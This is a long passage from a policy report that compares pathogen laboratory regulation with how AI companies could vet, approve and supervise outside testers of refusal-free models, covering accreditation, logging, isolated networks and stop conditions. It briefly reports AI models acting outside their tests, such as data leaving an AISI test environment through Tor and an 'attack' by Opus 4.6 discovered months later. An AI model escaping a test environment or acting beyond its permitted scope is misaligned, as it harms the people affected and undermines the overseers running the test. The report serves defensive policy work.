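A signed declaration is useful because a company that later discovers a lie in it can withdraw access without having to prove misuse. References from colleagues are probably the most informative part of the vetting, since people who have worked with someone for years may know things that aren't in any database.

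If a company still has little evidence about an applicant, it can start them on less dangerous work. They might test an older model whose abilities are already available in open-weight models, or work alongside an approved colleague for their first few projects. A year of careful work would give the company better evidence of how the tester handles dangerous material than a clean police certificate could.

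## Vetting the institutions, and who should approve them

A trustworthy tester can still work for an organisation that leaves its network unsecured or loses track of its files. For the same reason, the United States approves pathogen laboratories as well as the people who work in them. No outside authority approves the organisations that test AI models. The companies mostly choose who examines their models, including the helpful-only versions. This lets them keep out careless testers, but also avoid testers who are likely to find fault.

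### How a pathogen laboratory gets approval

An institution that wants to study a select agent must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture before it receives any. Its application names the agents, the planned work, the scientists in charge and the buildings and rooms they will use. The registration covers only those details and lasts at most three years. A university registered to study anthrax in one room has to amend its registration before it moves the work next door or adds another agent. Each transfer between laboratories also needs prior approval, even when both are registered.

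The Responsible Official, who nominates staff for the FBI's checks, must have authority to act for the institution and be able to get to the site during an incident. This official must inspect every registered space at least once a year and make sure staff correct any faults.

The institution must also write a security plan to prevent theft and unauthorised entry, a biosafety plan to keep staff from infecting themselves or anyone else, and an incident response plan for emergencies such as a missing vial, a spill or a power cut. Staff must review the plans every year and practise them in drills. If an agent goes missing or escapes, the laboratory must tell the government immediately and send a written report within seven days.

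Federal inspectors can visit before the government grants a certificate. They can also return at any time without warning and copy the records. The government can suspend or revoke a registration, and the institution can appeal.

Laboratories use four biosafety levels, with stricter containment for greater hazards. Level 1 is for organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill, and it requires little more than a sink and careful lab practice. Level 2 adds restricted entry and protective cabinets for moderate hazards such as salmonella. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and requires ventilation that draws air inwards. Level 4 is for agents such as Ebola, and scientists wear full-body suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets. The right level depends on the task as well as the organism. A hospital may examine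 a patient's sample for anthrax at level 2, but growing the bacterium in large quantities requires level 3.

Approval doesn't guarantee safety. In 2015 a private company in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, had shipped as dead. Dugway had been sending out such samples for more than ten years, and inspections had not caught the problem. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which run the Federal Select Agent Program, also have laboratories that the program regulates. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded in 2017 that the program was therefore not fully independent.

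Britain's security rules rely more on notification. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, a laboratory must notify the Home Secretary before it keeps or uses a listed pathogen, but it doesn't need a security certificate first. The police can then ask who has access, inspect the premises and order improvements, and the Home Secretary can bar a particular person from access. Separate safety laws require their own notices and licences. Notification lets work start sooner, but security then depends more on the authorities following up.

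### What approval costs

Strict rules can make research much more expensive. The best-known evidence is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2010). The PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, barred certain people from possessing select agents, and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act led to the present registration system.

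Dias and colleagues compared scientific papers on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, from before and after 2002. As a control, they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the rules do not cover. They found that the cost of select agent research rose roughly two- to fivefold, measured by papers published per million dollars of American research funding. Authors also began leaving the field faster, which did not happen in Klebsiella research.

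Other results were more encouraging. The number of papers per year rose, more scientists entered the field, and more institutions worked together. Research did not concentrate in a few gatekeeper institutions, though Dias and colleagues had expected it to. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research and shrank in anthrax research that did not need live, virulent bacteria.

The study can't show how much of the extra cost came from the rules. Funding for this research rose steeply after the anthrax letters of 2001, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may spend it less efficiently. Some of the money also went to new buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers, and a grant may take years to lead to a paper. The two- to fivefold increase is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the rules' effect. The study also can't separate the cost of registering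 institutions from the cost of checking people, because both began at about the same time.

Even the lower end of that range would hurt AI testing. Suppose testers have $10 million a year, enough for 20 assessments at $500,000 each. They could afford only ten if approval doubled the cost, and four if it raised the cost fivefold. The real increase would probably be smaller, since a tester who uses a model over the internet doesn't need special ventilation or sealed rooms. But much of the cost of approval is the same for any organisation, however few tests it runs. If an accountable official, secure machines and an annual inspection cost $300,000 a year, they would add $100,000 to each test for a group that runs three a year, and $10,000 for a group that runs 30. Research on select agents may have avoided concentrating in a few places because so much new money was available, and AI testers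 can't count on similar funding.

### Checks for a testing organisation

The pathogen rules translate fairly directly into checks that someone could make before an organisation receives a helpful-only model.

| Check | Pathogen laboratory | Testing organisation | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable person | Responsible Official | A senior person who can stop a test at once, and a deputy | Written authority from the organisation's head |
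| Scope | Named agents, work and rooms | Named model version, type of test, accounts and machines | A list that staff update before anything changes |
| Secure facility | Security and biosafety plans, containment to match the hazard | Secure storage for answers, and a test environment to match what the model can do | An outside check before the first run |
| Incident plan | Immediate notice, written report within seven days | Who stops the model, whom they tell and how soon | The record of a recent drill |
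| Funding and conflicts | No close equivalent | Income from AI companies, shares, family ties and past jobs | A declaration, with the main facts made public |

AISI's July 2026 incident shows why the incident plan needs a deadline for reporting. The institute stopped the runs quickly but took six days to tell OpenAI, whereas a select agent laboratory would have had to notify the government immediately. AISI had also kept an old decision to allow internet access while the models became more capable, which suggests that the accountable person should approve any change in conditions.

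The checks should also vary with the test, as biosafety levels do. A group that gives an older model multiple-choice questions needs good passwords and a place to store the answers, while one that lets a new model use hacking tools should have to show that the model can't reach the internet. If approval came in levels, a small group could start at the lowest one without paying for protections its tests don't need.

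Funding deserves more attention here than in vetting a laboratory, because a laboratory doesn't judge the company that supplied its cultures. A tester that gets most of its income from one developer has a reason to soften its findings. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests one, in which the companies pay into a common fund that the Frontier Model Forum helps start. That would make testers less dependent on any single company, but the Forum is the companies' own industry body, so someone else would need to decide which testers get the money.

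Working for several companies makes a tester less dependent on each. But Charnock and colleagues point out in their work on access levels that such a tester could carry know-how from one developer to another without meaning to. A conflict-of-interest check should therefore cover which rival developers an organisation tests for and whether the same staff do the work.

### What the existing standards require

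Three documents come closest to common rules for outside testing. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. The AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), from Brundage and colleagues, rate how much confidence an audit can support. They are easy to confuse with AL1 to AL3, which rate the access a tester receives. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how a company can meet its duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused.

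| | AEF-1 | AAL-1 to AAL-4 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sets | Minimum conditions for an outside test | Four levels of confidence in an audit | Duties for companies that sign |
| Who may test | Evaluators independent of the developer | Independent experts who disclose their financial ties | "Adequately qualified" independent evaluators |
| Access | "Sufficient" for the characteristics under test | Deeper at each level | "Appropriate" |
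| Who approves the tester | Nobody | Nobody yet, though its authors propose an accreditation scheme | The company |

AEF-1 is the most practical of the three for a single test. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". A tester could use that wording to argue for a helpful-only model whenever refusals would hide the ability being tested. But the standard doesn't list which tests need which kind of access, so a company could disagree and still say it follows it.

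The assurance levels instead describe how far an audit depends on trusting the company. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

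At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. This matters for helpful-only testing because a tester has to trust that the version it receives is as capable as the one the company will release. Vetting the tester doesn't stop a dishonest company from supplying a weaker version, and a tester who sees only text might not notice.

The EU code is the only one of the three backed by a legal regime, and the AI Act set August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's power to fine companies that break the underlying duties. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the code's central requirement, that companies "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and they must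 agree to protect commercial secrets. These requirements are sensible and resemble the checks in the first table.

Under the code, each company decides whether a tester is qualified. The code also lets a company go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while good testers are scarce, but it also gives a company that doesn't want outside testing a reason to judge testers more strictly.

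Governments have begun to write guidance too. In July 2026 a network of government AI institutes that includes the UK, the US and the EU published best practices for outside evaluators, whom it describes as crucial to trusted adoption of AI (NAAIMES, 2026). A new organisation can learn from this kind of guidance what to aim for, but it doesn't get a certificate to show a company.

### Approval by the company

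In other dangerous or sensitive industries, businesses usually can't refuse inspection. American law provides for government inspection of nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses. Charnock and colleagues collect these and other examples in their paper on embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the developer. AI companies' own safety policies give the companies much more discretion. Anthropic's policy provides for tests "by external parties as appropriate", Google DeepMind's uses the same qualification, and OpenAI promises independent evaluation "when available and feasible".

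There are good reasons to involve the company in the decision. It knows what its model can do, it can give access within days, and it bears much of the blame if a tester leaks something. It may also have evidence about a tester that no one else has, such as how that tester handled an earlier model. A company that had no say could reasonably refuse to hand over the most dangerous version of its model.

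A company can bias the evidence by choosing which testers to use or which results to publish, even when every tester is honest. Suppose five equally good organisations measure the same dangerous ability, and their scores are correct on average but vary by chance with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the company publishes only the lowest score, that score will on average be about six points too low (1.16 × 5). Inviting back the testers whose past results were mildest would create a smaller bias of the same kind if those testers tend to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A public record of every test a company commissions would also help, because readers could see which results are missing.

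A company can also change its mind about a tester. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without a test by AISI, for reasons that are unclear, and the institute had no right to insist on one. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessments. This would widen access considerably, but Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "unilaterally committing" to the plan, and a company can withdraw such a commitment without anyone else's agreement.

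### Approval by government: the American framework

Governments have information that companies lack, such as intelligence on hostile groups. They also have the power to make rules that bind every company, which the United States began to use over frontier models in June 2026.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold in a classified test. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory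 licence.

The trusted partners are not necessarily safety testers. The order gives them early access so that they can innovate securely and protect critical infrastructure, a purpose that fits a bank or a power company better than a group that measures whether a model could help build a weapon. A tester could presumably become a partner, but the order doesn't set criteria for choosing one. It does set conditions on the government's own access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. AI companies could reasonably ask the same of any tester.

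Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both descriptions can be true, because a company that can't tell which users are foreign may have to switch a model off for everyone. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates the models' return to 1 July.

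OpenAI then agreed to a government request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It released the model widely only after the administration approved the wider release in July, according to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress.

Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. Conner, writing for a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours innovation over regulation, calls it a de facto approval regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos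 may have been legitimate. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how the government used its power. Several of these writers suspect a political motive, because the administration had long been in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

That suspicion is hard to test because the administration did not publish the framework, which it finished at the start of August. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the framework's release (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the text of the framework and the documents that identify the trusted partners.

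On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Organisations that want to become trusted partners therefore still can't read the rules.

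The Federal Select Agent Program also involves national security, but it publishes its list of agents, its regulations, its grounds for refusal and an annual count of the people it turns away. A rejected laboratory can appeal. Government approval of AI testers could work the same way, keeping only the sensitive parts, such as the test questions, secret.

Nationality is a harder problem, because a government that approves testers may favour testers from its own country. In September the White House reportedly asked companies to hold back new models from AISI, which suggests that even a close ally can lose access. If export controls applied to a helpful-only model, an American company might be unable to share it with a tester in London or Paris, even if that tester had protected earlier models well.

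### When a test would otherwise be a crime

The company's approval is not enough for some tests, because a company can waive its own terms of service but not the criminal law. In Britain, for example, it is illegal to make sexual images of children, including with AI, so a tester who tested whether a model could produce them would risk committing the offence.

In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child abuse images. The plan also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government said it would bring together experts to design safeguards against leaks and to protect testers' wellbeing.

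Nothing else in AI testing resembles the pathogen rules as closely as this measure, since the state would name who may do work that is a crime for everyone else. The measure is also narrow, because the amendment would protect testers legally but a company could still decline to supply the model. An authorised charity could test an open-weight model straight away, but it would need the developer's agreement to test a closed model without refusals.

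Few tests in biology and cybersecurity need this kind of permission. Asking a model how to grow a pathogen is not usually an offence in itself, and attacking a simulated network is legal if the owner agrees. Requiring a state permit for every helpful-only test would therefore add delay without solving a legal problem, except where the answers themselves are illegal to create or possess.

### Approval by an independent accreditor

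An accreditor checks organisations against a published standard and gives a certificate to those that pass. In Britain, for example, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service already assesses ordinary testing laboratories against an international standard for competence, and customers can rely on the certificate without repeating the inspection.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar programme for AI auditors, with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. An organisation could be endorsed for biology but not cybersecurity, much as a laboratory registers for particular agents. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that Congress created in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit American companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

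This would keep the interests of the company under test out of the decision about who is competent. It could also save time, because an organisation would go through the checks once and show the result to every developer. The main obstacle is writing a standard detailed enough to inspect against and finding inspectors who understand both AI and security. Most of the best-qualified people work for the companies or the testers. If existing testers ran the scheme, they could set requirements that shut out new competitors.

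Illinois has already made outside audits compulsory without creating an accreditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028. New York had passed a similar audit requirement but removed it after months of negotiation strongly influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

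The Illinois law has useful rules on auditors' independence and access. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. WSGR Data Advisor adds that the developer must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but can set security and confidentiality rules.

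However, the developer hires the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. The law calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but standards for AI audits are much less settled than those for company accounts. The developer also redacts the report, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full version. The fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are small for companies of this size. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

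SB 315 also doesn't require companies to give testers a helpful-only model. The auditor checks whether the company followed the safety framework it wrote, so a company could pass without letting any outsider test a model that doesn't refuse. But the framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a company promises helpful-only testing there, the auditor can check whether the testing happened, and the company can face a penalty if it didn't.

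A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would fill this gap by having the government license the organisations that audit large developers, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the audit requirement in the Illinois law may make it more exposed to a federal challenge than the California and New York laws. The Illinois law lets developers follow a qualifying federal standard instead of the state's requirement, but only if that standard includes an equivalent independent audit.

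### Dividing the decision

The decision should be split between an accreditor, the government and the company, because none of them is well placed to make all of it. The accreditor is the best choice to judge whether an organisation is competent, secure and free of serious conflicts, because it can apply one standard to everyone. The government should give legal permission for tests that would otherwise be crimes and check organisations against intelligence records, since only it can do these things. The company should then choose from the accredited organisations for each model, and give written reasons if it turns one down. To limit the company's influence further, the accreditor could assign at least one of the testers.

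This arrangement would take years to build, and new models appear every few months. In the meantime, a company could publish its requirements for testers, as Anthropic already does for security firms that want its cyber models. It could also report how many organisations applied, how many it accepted and why it refused the others, without naming them. The figures alone might not show that it had turned away every applicant with a record of critical findings, so an outside panel should be able to read the individual decisions.

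A company could also accept others' approvals. If SecureBio has passed OpenAI's security checks, for example, Anthropic could accept the result and check only what is different about its own model. Sharing the checks would save small organisations the most money. But a tester wrongly approved by one company could then get models from several, so each company would have to tell the others promptly when it withdrew an approval.

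## Controlling the model and what it produces

Because vetting can't prevent every kind of harm, a developer also needs controls on the model, the network around it and the answers a tester takes away. Pathogen laboratories control their material with inventories, locks and permits. These methods work well for a model that stays on the developer's servers but less well for its answers, because anyone can copy text without removing the original.

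### How laboratories keep track of pathogens

A laboratory registered for select agents must keep an up-to-date inventory of everything in long-term storage. The inventory shows what each item is, where it came from, which freezer holds it, and who took it out, when and why. Staff must lock the freezers and log everyone who enters the area. For Tier 1 agents, the most dangerous group, the laboratory must have at least three barriers against theft, such as a fence, a card-controlled door and a locked freezer.

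The government's approval for a transfer between laboratories lasts 30 days. The receiving laboratory has two working days to confirm that the package arrived, and must report a package that is more than 48 hours late. The Federal Select Agent Program could account for all 231 transfers it approved in 2024. Of these, 181 went ahead, laboratories cancelled 47, and three were still waiting to ship at the end of the year.

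Laboratories must also report every theft, loss or release. A loss means staff can't account for some material, and a release means material escaped its primary containment or a worker may have been exposed. In 2024 there were no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases. One laboratory recovered its missing material, and the Federal Select Agent Program attributed the other eight losses to poor record-keeping. In some of these cases, staff had used or destroyed material without updating the inventory.

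None of the releases made anyone ill. Unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample, reported 190 of the releases. These laboratories also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards, so most of the people at risk worked in places that had not planned to handle a select agent.

### Two failures with anthrax

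In June 2014, a high-security CDC laboratory in Atlanta prepared anthrax samples for colleagues testing a faster way to identify bacteria. Staff treated the bacteria with acid, saw no growth after 24 hours and passed the samples to laboratories with less protection. About a week later, someone noticed bacteria growing on a plate left in an incubator. Dozens of CDC workers might have been exposed to live anthrax, though none fell ill.

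The CDC's investigation found that the laboratory had no approved written plan for the work and had not shown that its method killed anthrax spores. Staff had also used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have been good enough.

Dugway Proving Ground's shipments of live anthrax, which continued until 2015, had a similar cause. Dugway irradiated the spores to kill them, then checked a small sample for survivors. The radiation did not reliably kill every spore, and the check was too weak to show this. When the Defense Department retested 33 batches still in stock, 17 contained live spores. More than 80 laboratories in the United States and abroad had received material from Dugway.

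Inventories and transfer permits could not prevent either accident, because staff had wrongly classed the material as dead. Dead anthrax needs no transfer permit, and the people who received the material had no reason to think they needed protective equipment. The government later required laboratories to validate their methods for killing select agents and to keep a certificate for each batch.

A tester may remove the dangerous details from a transcript and declare the rest safe to share. Before the transcript leaves secure storage, a second expert could try to work out the missing details from what remains. If the second expert succeeds, the transcript is still dangerous.

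### Where the comparison holds

If testers use a model through an interface, the developer can switch it off in seconds, whereas a laboratory that has shipped a biological culture has to trust the recipient to destroy it.

A stolen file of model weights is harder to control than a stolen microbial culture. The thief can make a thousand copies without a laboratory or scientific skill, and an investigator who finds one copy can't use it to trace the others.

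The comparison with pathogens fits the model's answers least well. If someone copies all 200 transcripts in a folder, an inventory will still show 200. Pathogen inventories have a milder form of this problem, because a scientist could take a trace of bacteria from a vial and grow more elsewhere without changing the count. Laboratories partly make up for this by recording who opened the freezer. Testers could likewise record who opened each transcript, which is more useful than counting files.

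### The controls for a test, in order

The table lists the main controls in roughly the order a developer and a tester would set them up.

| Control | Harm it mainly addresses | Who has to run it |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest version that answers the question | Misuse, stolen logins, leaked answers | Both |
| Access limited by time, topic and volume | Misuse, forgotten accounts, copying of the model | Developer |
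| Named accounts | Stolen or shared logins | Both |
| An isolated network | The model acting outside the test | Usually the tester |
| Logs | Misuse that someone discovers later | Either or both |
| Live monitoring | The model acting outside the test, stolen logins | Both |
| Agreed stop conditions | Any harm already under way | Both |
| Incident notice | The same harm happening to other testers | Tester |
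| Secure storage or deletion of answers | Leaked answers | Tester |

In their work for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues recommend most of these controls and say the developer should be responsible for all the technical ones. That makes sense for passwords and time limits, which the developer sets. But the test environments that failed in July 2026 belonged to AISI and Irregular, so testers need clear technical duties too.

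The CDC's unnecessary use of a dangerous strain is a good argument for starting with the least risky version of a model. Suppose a tester has 100 biology tasks and the public model answers 70 of them. The tester needs the helpful-only model for the other 30, and perhaps for 10 of the 70 to check that the two versions are equally capable. This cuts the number of tasks given to the helpful-only model from 100 to 40. The tester can also write and debug the test on an older model.

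If logins expire automatically, a thief has less time to use a stolen one. The developer can also limit access by topic, removing only the safeguards that would interfere with the test, as OpenAI did with the biological safeguards for SecureBio. A cap on the number of requests makes it harder to copy the model through its answers, but a low cap can also keep testers from finding out what the model can do.

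**Named accounts.** *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) ranks threats to remote testing by the skill and intent each requires. Accidentally posting an access key in public ranks lowest on both, so even a well-meaning team should plan for it. If each tester has their own login and a physical security key, a leaked password is not enough to get in. The developer can also close one account without stopping the whole test and see whose account was misused.

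A model that uses tools should run on machines with no route to the public internet. The tester can store copies of common hacking tools inside the environment, which keeps much of the realism AISI wanted when it left internet access on. Before each run, a simple program should try to reach an outside website and cancel the run if it succeeds. That check would probably have caught Irregular's misconfiguration. Fictional targets should have addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, so that none of them shares an address with a real company.

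**Logs and live monitoring.** Live monitoring can limit the damage from an incident, while logs help investigators afterwards. The alert that exposed the July incident at AISI came on the third day, when data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. A less conspicuous connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

In a test of a helpful-only model, it is more useful to look for departures from the test plan than for dangerous content. An alarm for dangerous content is of little use because the tester routinely asks dangerous questions. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) suggests watching for signs such as a sudden rise in downloads, a login from an unexpected country or heavy use shortly before someone leaves their job. A program can detect these patterns without reading the content.

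**Stop conditions.** The two sides should agree in advance on what will stop a run, such as a connection to an unknown address, a message to a real person or the use of a password that isn't part of the exercise. A program should enforce these rules, since a model can do a lot of damage while people discuss whether to stop it.

False alarms matter more in long runs. If a false alarm has a 1% chance of stopping a run each hour, a 15-hour run has about an 86% chance of finishing, and a 43-hour run has about a 65% chance. Those run lengths are roughly the median times that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, respectively, took to break into AISI's simulated network. Pausing the run and saving its state is therefore better than ending it, because staff can resume it if nothing is wrong.

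**Incident notice.** OpenAI heard about AISI's July incident five days after it heard about Irregular's. With a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents, it would have known about both by 29 July and could have warned its other testers to check their networks.

The deadline should cover near misses as well as harm. American pathogen laboratories and their regulators also report near misses. The 14 security matters that the Federal Select Agent Program passed to the FBI in 2024 included a trespasser who never reached a registered area and a suspected phishing email. Hurel and colleagues also want testers to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours of discovering a dangerous ability.

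**Storage and deletion.** A tester should keep dangerous answers encrypted and apart from ordinary results, with a record of everyone who opens them. Deleting the answers quickly reduces the chance of a leak, but it prevents anyone from checking the scores or looking for an incident the tester missed. A reasonable compromise is to seal the answers for a fixed period and then destroy them, along with any copies in backups, emails and notes. Nobody can prove that no copy remains, so this control still relies on trust.

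Testers also need a procedure for answers that turn out to be more dangerous than expected. It should cover ordinary tests too, because dangerous results can appear unexpectedly, as when hospital laboratories find a select agent by accident. Without a procedure, a tester who expects harmless results may paste a dangerous answer into a shared document before anyone recognises the danger.

### Who keeps the records

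Developers and testers disagree about whether to keep logs, and both have good reasons. Developers want a record of every question and answer, because without one they may never learn that a tester was collecting instructions for a weapon. Testers often want the developer to keep nothing (zero data retention), so that secret questions can't end up in training data. A government's questions may be classified, since they can reveal which routes to a weapon its experts worry about most.

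Full logs create a second store of dangerous answers, in addition to the tester's own. But without logs, serious incidents can go unnoticed. Anthropic discovered the January attack by Opus 4.6 seven months later, which was possible only because the transcripts still existed. A 30-day deletion rule would have destroyed them. Someone should therefore keep the full record for perhaps a year, but it doesn't have to be the developer.

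Under split custody, the tester would encrypt and store the full text. The developer would keep the time, account and length of each exchange, and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the text. If the tester later changed or deleted an exchange, the remaining text would no longer match the developer's codes. Tlaie and Farrell propose a more elaborate version that stores the log on a blockchain so that every party can check it.

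They also suggest using hashes to confirm that nobody has swapped the model under test for another. This is less useful for a helpful-only model, because its parameters, and therefore its hashes, differ from those of the released model. The tester can confirm that the model stayed the same throughout the test, but not that it is as capable as the public one.

If the developer suspected misuse, someone would need to open the encrypted record. The tester, the developer and an independent body could each hold part of the key, with any two parts enough to open it. If a thief had a 5% chance of stealing each part, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least two would be about 0.7% (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). A tester also couldn't block an investigation alone, because the other two holders could open the record together.

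Split custody still requires the tester to trust the developer, because the questions pass through the developer's servers and the developer has to delete them as promised. A secure enclave, a protected area inside a computer chip that even the machine's operator can't read, reduces the need for that trust because the tester's questions are readable only inside it. Tlaie and Farrell consider it the most promising technical way to keep such material private. In March 2025, they thought it was unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support enclaves for AI models, so model size is probably now a smaller obstacle than rebuilding a company's systems around enclaves.

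Because an enclave hides misuse as well as secrets, a monitoring program would have to run inside it and send out only alerts. Both sides would have to agree in advance on what triggers an alert.

The third option is an on-site terminal, a computer at the developer's office with no internet connection and no way to copy files. Testers could use these terminals in embedded assessments, which they carry out inside the company. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work for security, but expect governments to resist foreign inspectors. They also note that AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to arrange visits. Until such an agency exists, they suggest voluntary visits.

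| Arrangement | Can the developer catch misuse? | Do the questions stay secret? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps full logs | Yes | No | A second store of dangerous answers |
| Zero data retention | Only during the test | Yes, if the developer keeps its promise | No evidence for a later investigation |
| Split custody | From patterns of use, or from the full text if two key-holders agree | Mostly | The developer still handles the questions briefly |
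| Secure enclave | Only through a monitor inside it | Yes | Expensive to set up |
| On-site terminal | Yes, by supervising the work | No | Travel, and room for only a few testers |

Split custody looks like the best choice for most tests over an interface, because it keeps evidence without giving the developer a permanent copy of the questions. It appears to have no published example in AI testing, so a company would need to try it on a low-risk model first. An enclave is worth the cost when the questions are classified, and an on-site terminal is better when the answers are exceptionally dangerous but the questions aren't secret.

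A government could instead run the model on its own classified computers. This would keep its questions secret, but the developer would have to send out a copy of the weights, a risk that testing through an interface avoids.

### Supervised access to pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues have proposed similar supervision for the biological data that developers use to train AI models. Their plan, published in February 2026, sorts new pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond. From level 1 upwards, each level adds controls to those of the levels below it.

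| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which covers most biology | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed | Logs, limits on downloads, alerts for unusual use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species or avoid detection | Accredited users | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
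| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use | A supervised computing environment |
| BDL-4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or better evade immunity | Users screened in advance | The same environment, with facial recognition and a full record of where data came from |

The case for controlling training data rests on early experiments. Two biology models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training. When researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, it got better at predicting the genetic sequences of such viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues based their levels on the assumption that data from experiments on what viruses do is especially dangerous, which they acknowledge is a weakness. Some models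 already predict how well a virus will grow or spread from its genetic sequence alone. If that approach works widely, data at the lower levels is more dangerous than they assumed.

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, where they send their code to the data instead of downloading the data and can take out only results that have passed a check. England's OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study health records this way. For pathogen data, the checkers would also block dangerous genetic sequences and laboratory instructions, and researchers could not take out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material.

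A company could use the same design to test a helpful-only model. The tester would read and score the answers inside the environment, then leave with the scores and a checked summary. This would make it much harder to leak a long protocol or working attack code, though it couldn't stop a tester from remembering a short answer. These controls would be excessive for asking an older model multiple-choice questions, but reasonable for testing a new model that writes complete laboratory plans.

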